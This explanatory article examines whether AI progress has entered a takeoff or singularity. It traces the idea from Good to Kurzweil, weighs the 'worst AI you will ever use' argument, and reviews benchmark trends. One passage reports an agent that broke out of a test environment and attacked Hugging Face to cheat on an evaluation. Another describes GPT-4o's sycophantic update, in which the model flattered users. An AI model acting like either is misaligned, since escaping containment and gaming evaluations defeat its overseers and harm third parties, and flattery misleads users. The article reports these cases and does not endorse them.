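# Is AI Progress Entering a Takeoff? Acceleration, Singularity Claims and the "Least Capable They Will Ever Be" Argument

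## What do "takeoff" and "singularity" mean, and who says one has begun?

In AI research, a takeoff is a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does more of the work of improving AI. "Singularity" is an older and looser word. In mathematics it means growth that would reach infinity at a finite date, and in ordinary use it means a point beyond which change is too fast to predict. Both ideas grew out of speculation in the 1950s and 1960s, and for a long time it was mostly futurists and science-fiction writers who discussed them. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies began using the words to describe the present. Other researchers, some at the same companies, describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady.

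The argument is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not they have been released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the well-known ones. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

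Models get better for two main reasons. A company can use more training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, which takes chips, electricity and money. Or its researchers can find an algorithmic improvement, a method that reaches the same ability with less compute. If a new training method halves the compute needed to reach a given score, the company can spend less or train a stronger model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better software can also be used immediately in the next round of research, whereas new chips and data centres take years to make. That is why most thinking about a near-term takeoff starts from software.

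### From Good to Kurzweil

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good sketched a mechanism in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In his famous 1965 statement of the idea, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

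Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong. People still use his argument, but they disagree about a gap in it. It shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the design would take. If each improvement is smaller and harder to make than the last, the machines could keep improving indefinitely while progress slows.

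The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its usual name, the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described it as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. Vinge credited an earlier use of the word to John von Neumann, who had spoken of ever-accelerating technology approaching some singularity in human history. But Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, while he himself considered superhuman intellect essential. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. He also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed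 to keep improving it.

Ray Kurzweil brought the term "singularity" to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with their machines around 2045. He wrote that growth rates would remain finite, unlike in a mathematical singularity, but would be so extreme that they would seem to tear the fabric of human history. He also wrote that several trends were approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential becomes noticeable. But a pure exponential has no knee, because the point where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the axes. At any date, the steep part can seem to be just beginning.

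By 2007 "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools (Yudkowsky, 2007). Kurzweil's school, "accelerating change", holds that technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did. Vinge's, the "event horizon", holds that once minds smarter than ours exist, we cannot foresee what they will do. Good's, which Yudkowsky shared, predicts an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which smarter minds make still smarter ones. The modest versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, extending today's smooth curves to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, contrary to Vinge, and that no intelligence explosion will bend the curves before then, contrary to Good.

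Evidence for a takeoff or singularity in one sense can count against it in another. A long, smooth exponential is what Kurzweil would expect, but it weakens the claim that an explosion is already under way.

Recent definitions of an intelligence explosion are more precise than earlier ones, but they still differ. Chan and colleagues use the term for a dramatic, AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies it more broadly, to the compression of decades of scientific and technological development in general. An explosion in the narrower sense could happen inside a few companies well before it had much effect on laboratories and factories. Neither definition requires growth to become infinite at a finite time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can outpace any exponential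 without doing so.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book's chapter on the subject, he thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely because the effort going into improving the machine would grow during the takeoff, while the difficulty of improving it further would probably fall. *Superintelligence 6* does not find this argument convincing and calls it one of the most controversial in the book.

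Timing a takeoff requires criteria for when it starts and ends. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes takeoff as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, but calls the criteria for whether this has happened generally ambiguous. Under Bostrom's scheme, nobody can tell which kind of takeoff they are in until it is nearly over.

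Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic output, which can be measured. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, and so on.) Takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling. In a slow takeoff, a period of very rapid growth would warn the world before growth became far faster.

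Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that weaker AI will probably transform the economy before powerful AI arrives. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that it would already be capable enough to have this effect. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the long dispute between the two men.

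AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. In its reading of the historical estimates, this has happened only twice, once between 4000 and 3000 BC and once, on sparser records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the arrival of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be close to unprecedented, although estimates of world output in 4000 BC are very unreliable.

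The label "slow" can be misleading here. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and a world that went from that pace to doubling every year might complete the change in under a decade. Christiano would call that slow and Bostrom moderate. A slow takeoff is not necessarily safe, either. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, and quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

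The economic test could also miss the start of a takeoff. A takeoff would presumably begin inside an AI company, and world output, which the test measures, could lag far behind events there.

### Four claims that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four claims as one: that AI progress is fast, that it is accelerating, that it has jumped, and that it will accelerate out of control.

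Suppose we had a perfect measure of AI ability, with no upper limit, and the best model's score rose by 20 points every year for five years. People might reasonably call that progress fast, if 20 points is a lot by the standards of other technologies, but it wouldn't be accelerating, because the gain is the same each year.

Now suppose the yearly gain rises from 20 points to 30 and then to 40. Progress on this measure has accelerated. But if each new model falls on the steepening curve, there has been no jump, or discontinuity. A jump is a result far above what the earlier trend predicted, such as a single release that gains 100 points at once. Even a jump need not lead to runaway progress, because it could come from one very good idea, with later models going back to gaining 20 points a year.

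Progress runs away only if each advance in AI helps produce the next one sooner, and this continues. It can begin without a sudden jump, and its early stages would look exactly like ordinary acceleration. A company that doubles its spending on chips and researchers will also speed up progress for as long as the money lasts. Calling an acceleration a takeoff therefore requires evidence that AI's own contributions are causing it.

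The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous. A quantity that doubles every year grows by a larger amount each year, but its growth rate stays constant. Two observers can therefore report acceleration or steady progress from the same data, depending on whether they look at amounts or percentages. A claim of acceleration means little without a stated measure.

### Who says it has begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known announcement that a takeoff had begun. *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's essay, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest is much milder. It predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that wonders will become routine. The singularity "happens bit by bit", along an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". This is Kurzweil's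 accelerating change described in Vinge's vocabulary. Altman also forecasts that systems capable of novel insights will likely arrive in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. These forecasts fit poorly with the event horizon metaphor, which implies that the future beyond it can't be predicted.

Altman was careful in describing the feedback loop. He said AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. As evidence, he said that scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before. He added that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if AI could do a decade of research in a year. The essay gives good reason to think that progress was fast and that AI had begun to contribute, but it describes the further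 acceleration only as what would happen if AI could do research that quickly.

The tone had changed by July 2026, when Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported similar descriptions from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who places us in the "foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who prefers "the AI exponential". Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That definition is much easier to meet than Vinge's, and AI systems that write code for AI companies arguably meet it. The article also noted that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

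Some of the July excitement came from an incident days earlier, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group whether this amounted to a singularity. Jackson thought it did not, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set them and OpenAI could still shut them down. He was right about the incident, but takeoff doesn't require that kind of independence. Good's argument applies even to a perfectly obedient machine, as long as it designs better machines.

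By late November 2026 there were more results to cite. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, describes six days in which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. In the same six days, he writes, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. He argues that AI now produces new knowledge and that people use some of it to build better AI. He writes that this case does not need every one of the week's results to hold up.

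The list strongly supports the first half. Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 was more than met, and the old complaint that models only remix what humans know is very hard to maintain. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Bauschard's closest example is OpenAI's proof in October that the exponent of matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI, is at most 9/4, down from the previous record of about 2.37. The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices get larger without limit, and a lower one need not make matrices of any practical size faster to multiply. Bauschard also emphasizes the startlingly short three months between Claude's partial result on the Riemann zeros and the announcement of a full proof, but one interval cannot establish a trend.

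The most authoritative warning is a paper that Chan and colleagues published on 28 September 2026, though they do not say that an explosion has started. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

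Chan and colleagues describe the same mechanism as Good, but with a workforce in place of the single machine. AI systems that can do AI research increase the effective number of researchers, and this larger workforce produces better and cheaper systems, which enlarge the workforce again. To estimate the size of the effect, they start from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's systems, and such AI does not yet exist.

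A larger workforce also doesn't necessarily speed up progress proportionally, and Chan and colleagues give four reasons. Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need compute and training needs data, however many researchers there are. Some tasks may resist automation. And some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

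Only the first of these frictions has a numerical estimate. Returns to research, written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the loop can sustain itself once AI does all the research. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. If r stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. In two of the three fields, however, the 90% uncertainty range extends below 1, where progress would fade instead.

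Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automating AI research have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They call for companies to report indicators that would reveal the start of an explosion, but admit in a note that nobody has yet precisely defined what that start would be. So there is no agreed way to test the declarations of July and November 2026.

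Others deny that there is anything to detect. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He argued that experiments in self-improvement gained a little over one or two cycles and then stalled, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in model design since 2023. He also observed that research spending had risen almost fivefold while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. The MMLU slowdown is weak evidence, because gains on any exam must shrink as scores approach 100%. The picture of people doing all the research is also out of date. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The core of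 the denial still stands, because nobody has yet shown a loop that keeps improving itself without people in it.

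## What follows if today's systems are the least capable there will ever be?

Many people who have no view on feedback loops still expect AI to keep changing their work, for the simpler reason that today's systems are the least capable there will ever be. This is very nearly true, and it is useful to anyone deciding how to use AI. People also cite it as evidence that AI is advancing rapidly, but it provides almost no support for that claim.

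### Where the saying comes from

The best-known version of this claim is by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School. His book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) gives four rules for working with AI, and the last is to assume that whatever AI you are using now is "the worst AI you will ever use". In the extracts published by Lynch Insights, he calls this a conclusion many of us find hard to grasp. He gave Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024) a modest reason for it: "We're early, early days still." He also worded the rule as an assumption, and such a rule can be sensible even if it is sometimes false, as when gun owners learn to treat every gun as loaded.

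Sam Altman put it more bluntly that spring, telling an audience at Stanford that GPT-4 was "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use", and by a lot. The transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), shows that he was defending OpenAI's habit of releasing imperfect products early so that people have time to adapt. Taken literally, the remark was doubtful even then, because the free version of ChatGPT still ran on the older and weaker GPT-3.5, which audience members without a subscription may have had to use.

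In the same talk, Altman said GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 and "we are not near the top of this curve", according to Maginative's *A conversation with Sam Altman on the possibilities of AI*. That forecast turned out well, but it is a much bigger claim than the one about GPT-4 and needs its own evidence.

Later retellings tend to blur Mollick's rule with predictions about how fast AI will improve. Big Think explains the rule and then adds his estimate that AI's capability doubles every five to nine months, as if one led to the other. *Worst AI Principle*, parmsam's short note on the book, summarizes the rule well by calling today's failures "the floor, not the ceiling". But it then advises readers to design their work as if the next iteration will have solved these specific weaknesses, and the rule doesn't support a date that close.

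### Why AI should not get worse

People usually repeat the saying without arguing for it, but an argument is easy to build from four premises, which differ a lot in strength. Developers can keep and copy the models they have trained, the methods for making them are published or leak, computing gets cheaper, and developers have little reason to replace a model with a worse one.

The safest conclusion is that a trained model can be kept. Training produces a huge set of numbers, the model's weights, which a company can store and copy like any other file. OpenAI had to rely on this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what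 we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

If every copy of a model vanished, its makers could train another if somebody still knew how. The leading companies publish less about their methods than they once did, but staff change employers and rivals often find similar methods on their own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Chinese companies are also close on some tests. Moonshot says its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Many organizations would have to lose the knowledge at once for it to disappear.

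A war or a chip shortage could interrupt the long trend toward cheaper computing. The argument does not depend on that trend continuing, though, because people can keep running last year's model as long as computing does not become much more expensive.

The weakest premise is the one about developers' motives, because a model can be worse in one respect and better in another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Developers can also make a model worse by misreading what users want. After the GPT-4o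 episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which suggests that short-term approval had counted for too much.

Competition usually corrects such mistakes, as it did in both cases, but only after users have noticed them.

### A floor says nothing about speed

If all the premises hold, the best model available at any time is at least as capable as the best model available at any earlier time. This doesn't imply any particular rate of improvement. It would be true even if ability never changed again, in which case today's systems would be tied with later ones for the least capable.

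Here are three invented histories of the best available model, scored on a perfect test with no maximum.

| Year | Levelling off | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 170 |
| 4 | 118.75 | 140 | 250 |

The yearly gain halves in the first history, stays at 10 points in the second and doubles in the third. In every year of every history, the current model is the least capable there will ever be. The first history never reaches 120, but the saying will always be true in it, even after the improvements become too small to notice.

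All three histories also look identical at the end of year 1. To tell which one is under way, an observer must wait for more scores or find out what is causing the gains, and the saying doesn't help with either.

Evidence favours a takeoff over steady progress only if it is more likely under a takeoff than under steady progress. The saying is about equally likely to be true in all three histories, so its truth should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance of a takeoff. The same was true of computers in 1960 and 1990, and no takeoff followed.

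### What the argument does support

The floor is still useful against the common prediction that AI cannot do something because it has just failed to do it. Nicholas Carlini, who researches the security of AI systems, once mistook the limits of the models of the time for limits of the technology. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he recalls being unimpressed by a succession of groundbreaking language models. One with 540 billion parameters could explain jokes, which he thought was cute, but he wanted to hear about it when it could do something useful. Language models later became extremely useful in his own work, and he wrote that he had been "very wrong".

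How long a claim that AI cannot do something will hold depends on the reason for it. If the only evidence is that current models fail, the claim could become false with the next release. Other limits are permanent. For example, no model can decode a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) without the key, because every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. Most claims about AI's limits fall somewhere in between. If someone argues that AI will struggle with a task because the relevant data are scarce, for instance, the question is whether the data might become more plentiful.

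The saying also supports keeping a list of failed tasks and trying them again with each new model, which takes little effort and makes sense even if progress is slow. It is not enough to justify decisions that are hard to reverse. A hospital that stops training radiologists because better models are coming is betting that they will come soon and be reliable enough for real work, and neither follows from today's systems being the least capable there will ever be.

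For the same reason, if a safety rule depends on a model being unable to do something dangerous, that inability needs regular retesting. The model's successor may be able to do it, and people should plan for that even though they don't know when it will happen.

### Which systems, exactly?

The highest capability any model has reached cannot go down, because building a weaker model later does not undo it. The same is true of any record, such as the pole vault record. Read this way, the saying is true without any of the premises above, and nothing about it is specific to AI.

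What people can use also depends on price, where they live and what developers choose to offer. In November 2026, Anthropic chose to offer less than it could. In September, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, adding that "progress will still seem fast". Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, described what Anthropic was doing about this.

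Anthropic took two separate measures that news reports tended to merge into a single pause. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous uses. It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Both measures widen the gap between the best existing model and the best one the public can use, without taking away any model people already have.

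Another measure slows the development of the most capable models. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company could extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

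Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop behind a takeoff, though it would do so only slightly. Amodei has proposed a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

These pauses are the clearest evidence against the idea that developers always offer the best they have. They hold available capability level for a while rather than lowering it, and competitors can keep releasing models in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic should go much further. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Even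 that would leave available capability roughly where it is, unless governments also forced companies to switch off existing models.

Individual users do lose models, however. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some of those who wanted it back had said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). GPT-5 did better on most tests, but some people thought GPT-4o was better for what they did.

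After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available for the time being through its API, which lets programmers build its models into their own software. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.1, which it removed from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Products and tasks that got worse

If "AI" means a named product, the saying is often false. Claude's answers became worse for some users in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind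 of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the program that picks each word miss the most probable one.

Anthropic took weeks to find all this. Its tests did not detect what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A developer may therefore not notice right away when its product gets worse.

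Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026. Besides lowering the default effort, Anthropic introduced a bug on 26 March that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept doing so on every turn, so Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it was doing what it was doing. Then, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

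The API was unaffected throughout, so on the same day the same model could perform worse in Anthropic's own programming tool than in software a customer built. The models were still improving. When Anthropic's engineers later asked two of them to review the faulty code with all the relevant context, Opus 4.7 found the memory bug and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

Mollick's rule can also fail from one question to the next within a single product, because one product name can cover several models. GPT-5 passes each question to one of several models unless the user pays to choose. After its release, Mollick himself complained, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, that people who asked GPT-5 would sometimes get the best AI available and "sometimes get one of the worst", possibly within a single conversation.

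A developer can also deliberately limit one ability while the rest of the model improves. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, so it first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, amid fears that more autonomous AI could supercharge hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

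The cut was real, but hacking ability still more than doubled from one release to the next. Somebody who wanted a freely available model for hacking lost less than those 9.5 points, because a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. Unless most developers make similar cuts, one company's restraint only slightly limits what the public can get.

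### Concorde, the Saturn V and the processor clock

Other technologies have gone backwards. From 1976 to 2003, Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, in about three and a half hours. The same trip now takes about twice as long. People still knew how to build Concorde, but it burned a lot of fuel and carried few passengers, and after a fatal crash in 2000 and a slump in air travel, its operators could no longer justify the cost.

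People can lose the ability to use a method even when the written instructions survive. The Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, last flew in 1973. It could send well over 40 tonnes towards the Moon, while the initial version of NASA's Space Launch System, which first flew in 2022, can send about 27. NASA kept the Saturn V plans, but the factories closed and the workforce dispersed. When NASA engineers took apart surviving engines decades later, they found that the original builders had made adjustments by hand that were not in the drawings.

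The usual reply is that software is much easier to preserve than aircraft, and it is right on the most important point. Keeping a Concorde flying took spare parts, mechanics and fuel, and a second Concorde cost about as much as the first, whereas a second copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. If engineers could have copied a finished Saturn V like a file, every copy would have included the builders' adjustments, and it would not have mattered that nobody recorded them.

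The reply is weaker for people who don't have a copy of the model's weights. If a company runs a model on its own servers and then withdraws it, users can't keep using it, even if the company still has the weights. Concorde's passengers were in much the same position when the airlines stopped flying it. Open weights solve this problem because, as Constantin notes, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

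A model also needs chips and software to run on, and Anthropic's bugs in 2025 show how much faults there can hurt its performance. Even an unchanged model can become less useful over time, because its training data doesn't cover later events and the programming tools it was trained to use may have changed.

Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor can take each second, is a better warning for AI because engineers never lost the ability to build what they had built before. Intel's chips went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold increase. At that pace they would have passed 5,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 gigahertz, because faster clocks produced more heat than a chip could get rid of. Manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip instead, so total computing power continued to grow even though progress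 measured by clock speed had almost stopped.

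## Has measured progress sped up?

A single AI benchmark tracks only one kind of improvement, and most benchmarks saturate within a couple of years, so researchers mostly use two other measures to compare the pace of progress over longer periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can do. On both measures, frontier models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. It is much less clear that the pace has risen again since then.

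### One score from many tests

The ECI gives each model one number, its ability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. The score a model should get on a benchmark rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores climb from near 0% to near 100% as ability rises.

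On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 160 should score 98%. The step from 130 to 140 adds 38 percentage points, while the equal step from 150 to 160 adds only 10. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would conclude that progress had slowed sharply. The index avoids this mistake by using harder benchmarks to tell the stronger models apart.

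Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. New results can therefore slightly change the estimated abilities of old models. A model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they took none of the same tests, as long as models in between took some of each one's tests.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and there is no maximum. A score of 150 means nothing by itself, but a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 100 to 110, though whether the scale achieves this is disputed. Developers can inflate their scores by training for the benchmarks in the index. This affects comparisons between companies more than comparisons over time, unless the practice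 is becoming more common.

### Ability measured in hours

The time horizon is measured in units of time, which anyone can understand. METR has put together more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to do many of them as quickly as they could. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful human times. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

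GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5's two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The people were also new to the material, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knew the code might need far less time, so METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a day of a professional's ordinary work.

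### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public test of whether progress has sped up. It covers four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon so that doubling at regular intervals would appear as a straight line. A straight line therefore means steady progress on all four measures.

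Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to each record. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, a pair of unconnected lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Four more trends curved upwards throughout. These were a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The last was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which rises to infinity at the date t₀ and so has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

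A sufficiently flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted the curve to earlier AI models only and measured its error on later ones, mainly those from the next six months. Then it added one more data point and repeated the test. Epoch AI also ran all the tests on data prepared in four ways, because frequent releases can look like faster progress even when the underlying pace is the same. The main conclusions held in all four.

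Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for older models, described each of these measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the older models had reached, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

Two lines with different slopes describe a single acceleration rather than a takeoff, but the study doesn't rule out a takeoff. On any one measure, several of the upward curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI also knew that reasoning models had been important when it chose where to divide the data, which gave the pair of lines an advantage.

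### How much faster?

Epoch AI previously estimated that the ECI of the best models rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a September 2026 update, which used only models released since the start of 2023, it estimated 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The faster rate is nearly the same in both estimates, but the slower rate is less certain, partly because it depends on which old models are included.

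METR's original paper of March 2025 found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times by year and got about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. The recent doubling time is usually given as about four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

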